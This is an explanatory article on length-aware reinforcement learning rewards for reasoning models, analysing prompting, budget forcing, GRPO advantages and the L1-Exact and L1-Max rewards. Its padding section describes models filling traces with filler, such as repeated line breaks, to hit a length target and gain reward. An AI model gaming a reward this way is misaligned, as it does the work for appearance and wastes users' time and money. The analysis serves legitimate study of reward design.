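# Length-aware rewards for following user-specified reasoning budgets

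## What a reasoning budget is and how a reward can teach it

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This written working is called a reasoning trace. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning that someone requests for a single response, usually as a number of tokens. Most models follow such a request only loosely unless they are trained to follow it. One way to train them is reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the trace's length as well as the answer.

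Length matters partly because a model produces its tokens one after another, so a longer trace costs more and keeps the user waiting. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) let six models reason with practically no limit, and their average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models, with 4 billion parameters, that kept reasoning on a fair number of prompts until they filled their context window, and scored near zero as a result. The evaluators had to impose a limit of 32,000 tokens, which they call arbitrary.

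Longer reasoning also improves accuracy, though how much depends on the task. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-4B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. It solved 9.2% of them with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 34.2% with 16,000 and 78.8% with 64,000. On easier mathematics, the gains end much sooner. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) puts the useful amount at 256 tokens for the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500. For programming tasks, *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found steep gains over the first few thousand tokens and then a plateau for most models, while one model, OpenReason-7B, did best on average with no reasoning. No developer can pick one length that suits all these tasks, and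 only the user knows how much money and waiting time an answer is worth.

### Kinds of request

A user can specify a reasoning length as an exact target, a ceiling, or an effort setting. With an exact target, the model should use the given number of tokens, and a trace that is too short misses the target as much as one that is too long. With a ceiling, the model may use fewer tokens than the given number but not more. An effort setting is a level such as "low" or "high", without a token count.

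Exact targets are an odder request than upper limits, since few people mind an answer that arrives early. But they let the user ask for more reasoning as well as less, and Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, say that models waste tokens on some problems and stop too soon on hard ones. Commercial systems mostly offer effort levels and token limits instead. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) lists low, medium and high effort for GPT-5 and o3-mini, and token budgets for Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*, a guide to its model-serving software, shows both for a single model. The software enforces the token budget as a hard limit, while the low-effort switch is only a hint and doesn't limit the length of the trace.

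A rollout is one response sampled from the model during training, and a rollout cap is the length at which the training software cuts it off, mainly to save computing time. Unlike a reasoning budget, the cap need not appear in the prompt. In the main runs of Zavidnyi and colleagues, the cap for Qwen3.5-4B was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and a rollout that reached it without an answer received no reward. This puts pressure on length even though nobody has requested a particular length, and a later section describes the effects.

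Evaluation software also caps response length, which can drastically lower a model's score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K as 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. The low score reflects truncation, which means the cap cut off responses before the model finished them.

### Asking in the prompt

The simplest way to set a budget is to write it in the prompt. In a book published in August 2026, Verma tested this by prompting two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens while solving GSM8K problems. Verma counted the reasoning tokens over five runs with different random seeds.

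| Model | Tokens requested | Tokens used (mean) | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

The request had some effect, but raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased Qwen3-8B's token use by only 70%, and the model exceeded the 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems. Verma concludes that a prompted budget is advisory in both directions. The overshoot at 256 is a failure on any reading, but the conclusion seems too harsh at 1,024. The prompt set a ceiling, so using 735 tokens is what a user should hope for, and the model exceeded 1,024 on only 15.7% of problems.

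The flat accuracy also deserves some caution, because GSM8K is easy for these models and left little room for extra reasoning to help. Verma attributes the small changes to noise between seeds. The book doesn't give the wording of the request, and another wording might do somewhat better.

A harder test supports the same conclusion. Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted a sentence stating the budget at the start of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning on AIME, while leaving it free to write up to 64,000 tokens. The model averaged 27,300 tokens without the sentence and 23,400 with it, whether the stated budget was 4,000 or 16,000, so the number itself made no visible difference. Accuracy with the 4,000-token budget stayed at 76.1%, which is unsurprising given how little the model's behaviour changed. Moving the sentence to the system prompt or the user's message had only a marginal effect.

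### Measuring adherence

The error column above is a signed mean error:

(mean tokens used − tokens requested) ÷ tokens requested

The signed mean error shows whether a model tends to run long or short, but it can be small even when individual misses are large, because overshoots and undershoots cancel. Suppose a user requests 1,000 tokens and half the responses take 500 while the other half take 1,500. The signed mean error is zero, although every response missed by half the budget.

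Root-mean-square error removes the cancellation by squaring each response's relative miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives 50% in this example. The two measures differ widely in practice. For their exact-target model on mathematics, Aggarwal and Welleck report a mean error of 3.01% and a root-mean-square error of 18.44%.

When the budget is a ceiling, the natural measure of adherence is the share of responses that stay within it. This share doesn't reflect how far the other responses run over. A model that writes no reasoning also scores 100%, so any adherence figure needs an accuracy figure beside it.

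The accuracy-budget curve plots accuracy against tokens. Its shape depends on whether the horizontal axis shows the tokens the software allowed, the tokens the prompt requested or the tokens the model used. Verma raised the cap for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 256 to 4,096 tokens, and accuracy rose from 51.55% to 93.18%. Plotted against tokens allowed, the curve climbs until about 1,024 and then levels off. But mean use rose only from 235 to 293 tokens, so the same data plotted against tokens used make an almost vertical line. That line could be misread as showing that a few more sentences of reasoning nearly doubled the score, when accuracy rose mainly because more responses got as far as an answer.

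Plotting accuracy against requested tokens makes a model that exceeds its budget look more efficient than it is. In Verma's prompted test, such a plot would show Qwen3-8B reaching 92% accuracy at the requested 256 tokens, although it used 433. Plotting accuracy against tokens used is fairer, and Aggarwal and Welleck present their results this way.

How long a model reasons depends partly on how its attempt at the problem goes. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled responses to AIME problems until all of them fell under a chosen limit, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Their explanation is that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. A decline like this is not evidence that reasoning does harm.

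### Forcing a length during generation

*s1* is better known for budget forcing, which controls the length of a model's reasoning by intervening as it writes, without training it to follow a budget. Muennighoff and colleagues applied this method to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning traces. To shorten a trace, their software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model must answer from what it has so far. To lengthen one, the software prevents the model from producing that marker and appends the word "Wait", after which the model continues reasoning and often rechecks its work.

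Budget forcing is a very reliable way to keep a model within a limit. The team compared it with stating the limit in the prompt, and measured control as the share of whole evaluation runs, rather than single responses, that stayed within the limit. The prompted limit held in two of five runs, while budget forcing held in all five, as it must by construction. The team also tried stating the limit as a number of reasoning steps of about 100 tokens each. When that limit was low, the model wrote fewer steps but made each one longer, so the total length barely changed.

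The method is less effective at lengthening reasoning than at shortening it. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of thirty, and levelled off once the software had suppressed the ending six times. Suppressing it more often risked repetitive loops. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) separately tested repeated "Wait" insertions and found that accuracy kept falling as average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens.

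Closing the trace early and making the model answer works better than plain truncation. Zavidnyi and colleagues used this method to raise Qwen3.5-4B's score from 4.0% to 60.3% with about 4,100 tokens in total on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Often the model could already give the right answer but had not stopped to give it. On AIME, the same intervention yielded only 9.4%, compared with 79.4% when the software waited until 64,000 tokens, because the model's reasoning had not got far enough when it was forced to answer.

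Aggarwal and Welleck object that cutting off the reasoning when it reaches the budget often interrupts a step. NVIDIA's version reduces this problem by allowing an extra 10% of the budget so that the model can finish its sentence. But the truncated trace is still the beginning of a long solution, and a user with a 4,000-token budget would be better served by a short one. Training has to change how the model reasons for it to produce a short solution.

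### From a correctness reward to a length reward

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts a problem and a program compares its final answer with the known one. The correctness reward is typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in its successful attempts, so nobody has to write worked solutions.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round goes as follows.

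1. Sample a group of rollouts for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; the JetBrains team behind *Budget Internalization* used eight.
2. Score each rollout with the reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result is the rollout's advantage, and every token in the rollout receives it.
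5. Update the model, so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain from moving a token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

The older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other rollouts in its group.

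Take a prompt that asks for 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a reward for correctness only. Four rollouts come back.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | 900 | correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | 1,500 | wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.433 and the wrong one gets −0.75 ÷ 0.433. Rollouts B and C have the same advantage, even though B nearly matched the request and C was three times the requested length. Shuffling the lengths among the four rollouts, or changing the request to 5,000 tokens, would not change any figure in the last column, so this reward does not push the model towards any length.

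The update step complicates this slightly because GRPO's original formula divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token of A carries 7.5 times the weight of a token of C. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias towards short correct answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that wrong answers create an opposite bias towards length, and judges the net effect in GRPO to be small because the two roughly balance. Neither bias depends on the number in the prompt, so neither can teach a model to follow it.

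A length term in the reward can teach the model to follow the budget. Suppose the 1,000 tokens are a ceiling and the reward deducts 0.2 from any rollout that exceeds it. C now earns 0.8 and D earns −0.2. The advantages become +0.70 for A and B, +0.30 for C and −1.71 for D, so C's correct answer is still reinforced, but less than the correct answers that stay within the budget. All the rollouts in a group share one prompt and therefore one budget, so the model can learn to adjust its length to the number only if training includes prompts with many different budgets.

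This reward is additive because it sums a correctness reward and a length term. A gated reward includes the length term only when the answer is correct, so D would score 0. The choice barely changes the advantages in this group, but it matters on hard problems, where all four answers may be wrong. In that case, an additive reward still gives higher scores to the rollouts that kept to the budget, so training reinforces wrong answers of the right length. A gated reward gives all four the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group.

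When a problem is easy enough that all four answers are correct, a reward for correctness alone gives every rollout an advantage of zero, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out of training. If the length deduction is added and only C exceeds the budget, the rewards become 1, 1, 0.8 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when scores vary little, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so C gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as D received for a wrong answer in the first example. C would get the same advantage if the deduction were only 0.001.

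## L1-Exact: rewarding a model for hitting a requested number of tokens

Aggarwal and Welleck used a very simple reward to teach a model to hit an exact token count. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and every token by which the response misses the requested length subtracts a small fixed amount. They call the training method Length Controlled Policy Optimization and the resulting model L1-Exact. Other teams have since reused the reward in larger models, with mixed results.

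### The reward and the training setup

Each training prompt is a mathematics problem that ends with an instruction such as "Think for 1000 tokens." (The Aggarwal and Welleck project page has "exactly 1000 tokens" instead.) The training program picks the number at random between 100 and 4,000, with every value equally likely. It then scores the response:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |tokens requested − tokens used|

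The constant α (alpha) is the penalty for each token above or below the requested length, and Aggarwal and Welleck set it to 0.0003. A miss of 1,000 tokens in either direction therefore lowers the reward by 0.3. At a miss of about 3,333 tokens, the penalty cancels the reward for correctness, and a correct answer earns the same as a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. Misses that large are rare when requests and responses both stay below about 4,000 tokens, so a correct answer almost always earns more than a wrong one.

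The penalty depends on how many tokens the model misses the target by, so the same percentage miss is penalized less for shorter requests. A 10% miss lowers the reward by 0.108 when the request is 3,600 tokens but only by 0.015 when it is 512. BudgetThinker, which a later section covers, scores the relative miss instead.

Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a context window of 24,000 tokens. They trained it further on the same 40,000 problems, which come from AIME, the easier AMC competitions and two other collections. They ran GRPO for 700 steps and limited the context to 4,000 tokens because they lacked computing power. They did little tuning, so a better value than 0.0003 may exist.

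The table illustrates the length term with two scores for each of the four rollouts from the previous section, one for a request of 1,000 tokens and one for a request of 3,000.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward (1,000 requested) | Advantage | Reward (3,000 requested) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | correct | 0.82 | +0.71 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| B | 900 | correct | 0.97 | +1.06 | 0.37 | +0.16 |
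| C | 3,000 | correct | 0.40 | −0.25 | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| D | 1,500 | wrong | −0.15 | −1.52 | −0.45 | −1.43 |

With correctness as the only reward, A, B and C all had the same advantage. Now training reinforces B most strongly after a request for 1,000 tokens and C most strongly after a request for 3,000, so the model can do well on both prompts only by adjusting the length of its response to the number requested.

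C's advantage of −0.25 means that training makes a correct solution less likely. *DRPO*, which proposes a method for shortening reasoning, identifies this as the root cause of the accuracy models lose when developers add length rewards to GRPO. The problem seems smaller here than in methods that shorten all reasoning, because L1-Exact's training discourages C only when the prompt asks for a much shorter solution. C also can't fall below the average unless other rollouts are correct. If the other three had all been wrong at exactly 1,000 tokens, C would have earned 0.4 against their 0, for an advantage of +1.73.

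### When every answer in the group is correct

Now take an easier problem, again with a request for 1,000 tokens, on which all four rollouts are correct and close to the target.

| Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | +1 |
| 1,100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so dividing by the standard deviation turns a reward 0.015 above the mean into an advantage of 1. A correct answer that misses the requested length by 100 tokens gets an advantage of −1, not far from the −1.52 that D got for a wrong answer. A reward difference of 0.03 changes the advantage by 2 here, compared with about 0.07 in the mixed group.

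Changing α does not change these advantages. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general argument in *LEAD*. When all the answers are correct, the correctness reward adds the same constant to every score, and subtracting the mean removes it, leaving only the length term multiplied by its weight. The standard deviation is multiplied by the same weight, so dividing by it cancels the weight. With α ten times smaller, the four advantages would still be −1, +1, −1 and +1. They would also be the same if the two misses were one token each instead of 100.

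The same cancellation happens when all four answers are wrong, so training would reinforce wrong answers of exactly 1,000 tokens as strongly as the correct ones in the table.

Lowering α favours correctness over adherence to the requested length, as Aggarwal and Welleck describe, but only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. On problems that the model always or never solves, α has no effect on the advantages, however small it is.

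This may help an exact-target model. Once all the answers are right, only length is left to improve, and a full-sized signal helps the model improve it. But a model can't control its length to the token, so when all the rollouts land close to the target, the differences between them are mostly chance, yet they still produce a full-sized signal.

One remedy is to leave out the division, which would shrink the advantages in the table to ±0.015. *GDPO* (2026) instead proposes normalizing the correctness and length rewards separately within the group before adding them. In an all-correct group, the correctness part is then zero and the length part is ±1 times the developer's chosen weight, so a weight of 0.2 yields ±0.2. A final rescaling preserves the contrast between groups because it applies to the whole batch. Wei and colleagues adopt this method but adjust the weights during training. They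 argue that no fixed weight suits a whole training run, because length differences become less informative as responses settle near the same length.

### Accuracy at different budgets

Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact on four sets of mathematics problems, requesting 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens, and compared it with the original DeepScaleR model using s1's budget forcing. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1-Exact's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher, and at least double that of budget forcing. They attribute this to budget forcing often cutting solutions off in the middle, while L1-Exact has learned to write solutions that fit.

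In both methods, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the trace adds about the same number of points. The slope is 0.24 for L1 and 0.37 for s1. L1 is more accurate at short lengths, but its lead shrinks as the budget grows because s1 gains about one and a half times as much from each doubling. The authors interpret L1's gentler slope as a sign of better performance at short lengths, but a model that gained little from extra reasoning would also have a gentle slope.

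Some of L1-Exact's lead may also come from its extra training in a short context rather than from learning to follow a requested length. It had 700 more training steps in a 4,000-token context, which pushes a model toward shorter traces even without a length request. Budget forcing was applied to the original DeepScaleR model, which had no such training and usually wrote much longer traces. Aggarwal and Welleck did train a suitable control, Agentica-4K, which is the same DeepScaleR model with further training in a 4,000-token context but no length requests. Budget forcing on Agentica-4K would have separated the two effects, but they applied it only to the original model.

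Comparing L1-Exact with Agentica-4K shows how much length control lowers accuracy. L1-Exact scored about 1% lower on average, and most of the difference came from AIME, where an unconstrained model can use many more tokens on a hard problem. On the 2025 AIME, Agentica-4K solved 25.4% of problems and L1-Exact solved 22.5%, a gap of less than one problem in thirty. On the 2024 exam, the gap was wider, at 32.1% to 24.8%. The original model with its full context scored 27.3% on the 2025 exam and 40.2% on the 2024 exam, so on the 2024 problems the short training context lowered accuracy about as much as length control did.

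At short lengths, L1-Exact can also be compared with models that do no long reasoning. The comparisons use averages over the four mathematics sets, with L1-Exact's requested length chosen to match the other model's length.

| Compared model | Its tokens | Its accuracy | L1-Exact tokens | L1-Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 752 | 41.0% | 758 | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 824 | 41.2% | 820 | 41.9% |
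| GPT-4o | 840 | 45.6% | 859 | 42.2% |

The paper's best-known claim is that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1-Max, beat GPT-4o at equal length. L1-Max is the variant whose reward treats the requested length as a maximum. L1-Exact scored 3.4 points below GPT-4o and no better than the small Qwen model, which is from the same family but has had no reasoning training. So at about 750 tokens, L1-Exact's training in long reasoning gave it almost no advantage over an ordinary model of its size. It's still impressive that it performed about as well as a Llama model nearly fifty times larger.

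Outside mathematics, accuracy again rose with the budget on GPQA and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The relationship was weaker on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, probably because extra reasoning seldom supplies a missing fact. Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1 approached or matched Agentica-4K on these tests. *LACONIC* (2026) later reported a larger loss of accuracy. Averaged over the three tests, L1-Exact scored 28.25%, 4.01 points below the unconstrained model, while using 43% fewer tokens. Its 22.9% on GPQA is slightly worse than guessing among four options, so the GPQA comparison is weak evidence about reasoning at any length.

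### How closely the model keeps to the number

Aggarwal and Welleck report the mean error, in which overshoots and undershoots cancel, and the root-mean-square error, in which they don't. In the table, L1-Exact+ is L1-Exact after 500 more training steps.

| Test material | Model | Mean error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | L1-Exact | 3.01% | 18.44% |
| Mathematics | L1-Exact+ | 3.15% | 10.04% |
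| General reasoning (GPQA, LSAT) | L1-Exact | 21.22% | 31.37% |
| General reasoning (GPQA, LSAT) | L1-Exact+ | 10.89% | 16.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | L1-Exact | 40.54% | 42.61% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | L1-Exact+ | 23.57% | 33.48% |

For a user who sends one question, the 18% error matters more than the headline 3% mean error. On a request for 2,048 tokens, 18% is a typical miss of about 370 tokens. The 3% is the better guide for someone with a thousand questions and a total budget, because the misses will largely cancel.

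On MMLU the two measures are almost equal, which happens when most misses go in the same direction and are of similar size. The model is consistently off there, whereas on mathematics its output lengths scatter around the target. The error of about 40% on MMLU is between the 28% undershoot and the 69% overshoot that Verma measured for Qwen3-8B without length training. The models and questions differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that much of the precision L1-Exact learned on mathematics doesn't carry over to general knowledge.

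The extra 500 steps nearly halved the root-mean-square error on mathematics and also helped on the other tests, although all the training problems were mathematical. But accuracy fell slightly at high budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that L1-Exact had gained some accuracy by exceeding its budget on hard problems, and that stricter adherence prevented this.

Other teams have found adherence harder to teach. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a model had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target value. Only one of the budget rewards the researchers tried produced consistent adherence. It allowed a margin of error that narrowed from 600 tokens to 100 over the first 1,000 steps, so that the model could learn the task before the margin became tight. The model still ended up less accurate than one trained with the original reward.

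*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) applied the L1-Exact reward, with the same α, to QwQ-32B, a model about twenty times larger than DeepScaleR. To make the task easier, the team replaced the continuous range of requests with a few fixed ones, which in the main run were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. The length penalty fell slowly, though it had fallen quickly in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. By the end of training, QwQ-32B did not keep strictly to its budget, so the team tested its accuracy only with the 10,000-token request.

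They don't know the cause and wonder whether a larger α would have helped. But with requests this long, the length term can already reduce the reward by as much as 0.6 for a 20% miss, far more than it did for most misses in the original experiment. They also give a simpler explanation, which is that the run was too short.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar simplification. The developers used five fixed budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens and trained for about 300 steps with the exact-target reward. This stage prepared the model for about 100 steps with the ceiling reward, which were meant to shorten the reasoning where possible.

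### Padding

When a problem is easy, an exact target encourages padding, which is text a model adds only to reach the requested length. Suppose a user requests 3,000 tokens and the model has the correct answer after 900. If it stops there, it misses the target by 2,100 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.63, to 0.37. If it writes another 2,100 tokens without changing the answer, the reward is 1. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward encourages the model to fill the budget even when fewer tokens would be enough.

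The formula gives 2,100 tokens of blank lines the same reward as a careful check of the same length, unless the check corrects a wrong answer and so earns the correctness reward. On problems where the first answer is nearly always right, checking therefore has little advantage over blank lines.

The published results make it almost certain that L1-Exact writes far more than it needs to on easy mathematics. It solves 70.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, with an average of 583 tokens. On mathematics it misses the requested length by only about 3% on average, so when asked for 3,600 tokens it writes roughly 3,600 on the same problems. That is about 3,000 more than it needs on most of them. *e1* (2025) criticizes exact requests in general for using the stated number of tokens however hard the question is. The model in that study, trained with an effort setting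 instead, used only about 20% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

It is less clear what the extra tokens contain. Aggarwal and Welleck counted words typical of different kinds of reasoning in outputs of 512 and 4,096 tokens, adjusting for length. Words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in the longer outputs, and words that introduce a conclusion were two to ten times as frequent. Most words associated with exploring new approaches were rarer, but "Alternatively" was not.

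This rules out the crudest kind of padding, since blank lines and random characters would have made all these words rarer. But a model would check its work more often whether it was using its budget well or had already finished and was repeating its work until it reached the target. The large increase in concluding words looks more like repetition, because a problem needs only one conclusion.

The paper's one worked example favours the first account. The problem is to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With 512 tokens, L1-Exact chose the right method but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and gave a wrong final answer of about 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, checked the square root and reached the correct answer, 540. The larger budget may have prevented the addition error, which is the kind of mistake that checking catches.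 However, this is a single pair of responses, and the authors chose it.

The formula counts the whole output, so the model could also have padded its final answer. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the ratio of reasoning to answer was fairly stable across lengths and that the answer stopped growing at the longest lengths, so most of the extra text was in the reasoning.

The MMLU errors suggest a limit to padding. They are largest at long targets, which the authors attribute to long reasoning being mostly unnecessary for such questions. This implies that the model stopped early. Token counts in *LACONIC* are consistent with that, since L1-Exact averaged 766 tokens on MMLU and 1,475 on GPQA. A model that had learned to fill any budget with filler could also do so on a general-knowledge question. L1-Exact seems instead to have learned ways of extending mathematical work, and it has fewer of them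 when there is nothing to calculate. The additional 500 training steps reduced the MMLU error to 24%, so the model may have learned to lengthen those answers as well.

Studies of related rewards show that models sometimes produce filler, but not always. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model that answers questions about charts was rewarded for longer reasoning and sometimes padded it with line breaks or repeated characters. The researchers warn that training may never recover once this starts. They responded by raising the length threshold in stages and giving no reward to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a mathematics model's reward depended on format and length, and the longest repeated passage in its outputs shrank after the first 15 steps and stayed short. That measure would not detect a model repeating itself in new words,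 and neither study used an exact length target.

Measuring padding requires knowing when the model has settled on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds this point by interrupting the reasoning after each step, forcing an answer and noting when the answer last changes. About half of all reasoning tokens came after that point, even though these models had no length target to fill. *APR* (2026) similarly classes nearly 45% of ordinary reasoning as redundant, and reports that a model that has reached a complete answer keeps it about 96% of the time. Text after the answer is therefore normal in reasoning models, so its presence doesn't prove that a length reward caused it.

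A convincing test would force L1-Exact to answer early at several requested lengths and check whether the share of tokens after its last change of answer grows with the requested length. No published study appears to have done this or measured filler in L1-Exact's traces in any other way.

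## L1-Max: rewarding a model for staying under a ceiling

An exact target wastes tokens on easy problems, so Aggarwal and Welleck also trained L1-Max, a model that treats the number in the prompt as a maximum. They started from L1-Exact, which could already follow a requested length, and trained it for another 120 steps. Prompts that set a maximum end with an instruction such as "Think for maximum 1024 tokens." They also included some prompts that asked for an exact length and scored those with the exact-target reward, so L1-Max learned to follow both kinds of request.

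### The ceiling reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (ceiling − tokens used) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. A correct response that uses exactly the permitted number of tokens earns 0.5. The reward rises by α for each token under the ceiling, up to 1, and falls by α for each token over it, down to 0. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length.

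The reward is gated because the formula multiplies the correctness and length terms. It therefore can't reinforce wrong answers of the right length, as L1-Exact's reward can. But it also provides no training signal about length on problems the model never solves, where the model may be most likely to exceed the ceiling.

The 0.5 gives a correct response slightly over the ceiling a higher reward than a wrong one. Without it, a correct response exactly at the ceiling would earn nothing.

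The gradual slope helps when all the correct rollouts are too long. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 tokens and four correct rollouts take 1,200, 1,400, 1,800 and 2,400 tokens. A hard cutoff would give each of them a reward of 0, leaving GRPO without the within-group differences it needs to learn. With α at 0.0003, their rewards are 0.44, 0.38, 0.26 and 0.08, and their advantages range from +1.09 for the shortest to −1.53 for the longest.

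A hard cutoff works with GRPO whenever a group contains both correct rollouts within the limit and rollouts that fail, so Aggarwal and Welleck's claim that the soft slope is necessary is too strong. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a hard limit of 8,192 tokens and counted every longer response as wrong. More than 45% of responses hit the limit at first, but training reduced the model's average length on four mathematics sets from 10,177 tokens to 2,915 and its accuracy by only 1.6 points.

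### Two values of α

The reward's behavior depends heavily on α, but it is unclear which value was used to train L1-Max. The paper gives 0.0003 for the exact-target reward but no value for the ceiling reward. The usage instructions in Aggarwal and Welleck's code repository don't give one either. Liu and colleagues, who retrained the method as a baseline, used 0.01 for the ceiling reward and say they followed L1's settings.

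The reward moves from 0.5 to either end of its range over 0.5 ÷ α tokens. That distance is about 1,667 tokens on each side of the ceiling when α is 0.0003, and 50 tokens when α is 0.01. The table applies both values of α to the four rollouts from the earlier sections, with a ceiling of 1,000 tokens.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | Reward (α = 0.0003) | Advantage | Reward (α = 0.01) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
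| A | 400 | correct | 0.68 | +1.23 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 900 | correct | 0.53 | +0.74 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | 0 | −0.98 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1,500 | wrong | 0 | −0.98 | 0 | −1 |

With either value of α, C's correct answer earns no more than D's wrong one, because it is 2,000 tokens over the limit. The two values give different rewards for smaller overruns. A correct answer of 1,100 tokens would earn 0.47 at the lower α and nothing at the higher one.

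With a penalty of 0.0003 per excess token, the ceiling is quite soft. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 tokens, and the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 60% of the time with 1,800. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 at the ceiling and 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.16 at 1,800 tokens, so training favours exceeding the ceiling. The model can also exceed every ceiling by the same number of tokens before the reward reaches zero, so with a ceiling of 512 tokens, a correct answer still earns some reward at 2,100 tokens, about four times the permitted length.

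At 0.01 the reward is close to a hard cutoff. The four overlong rollouts in the earlier example would all score 0, so the reward would lose most of the benefit of a gradual slope.

### A ceiling that also asks for brevity

The lower α also has an effect that a user might not expect from a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 3,000 tokens and all four rollouts are correct and within it.

| Tokens | Reward (α = 0.0003) | Advantage | Reward (α = 0.01) | Advantage |
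|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.95 | +1.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | +0.43 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,900 | 0.53 | −1.28 | 1 | 0 |

All four responses did what the prompt asked, but with α = 0.0003, training discourages the two longer ones. With α = 0.01, it neither encourages nor discourages any of them. In L1-Exact, changing α made no difference in a group of correct answers, because dividing by the standard deviation cancelled it. In L1-Max, α also determines how far below the ceiling the reward stops rising, and the division can't cancel that.

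For any ceiling below about 1,667 tokens, a shorter correct answer always earns more under the lower α, because even a zero-length answer would earn less than the maximum of 1. Aggarwal and Welleck describe this as an incentive to save tokens where the model can do so without losing correctness. But the reward can also favor shorter answers that are less accurate. With a ceiling of 1,000, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time in 900 tokens earns 0.48 on average, while one that solves it 85% of the time in 400 tokens earns 0.58. With α at 0.01, the averages are 0.90 and 0.85, so the more accurate model earns more.

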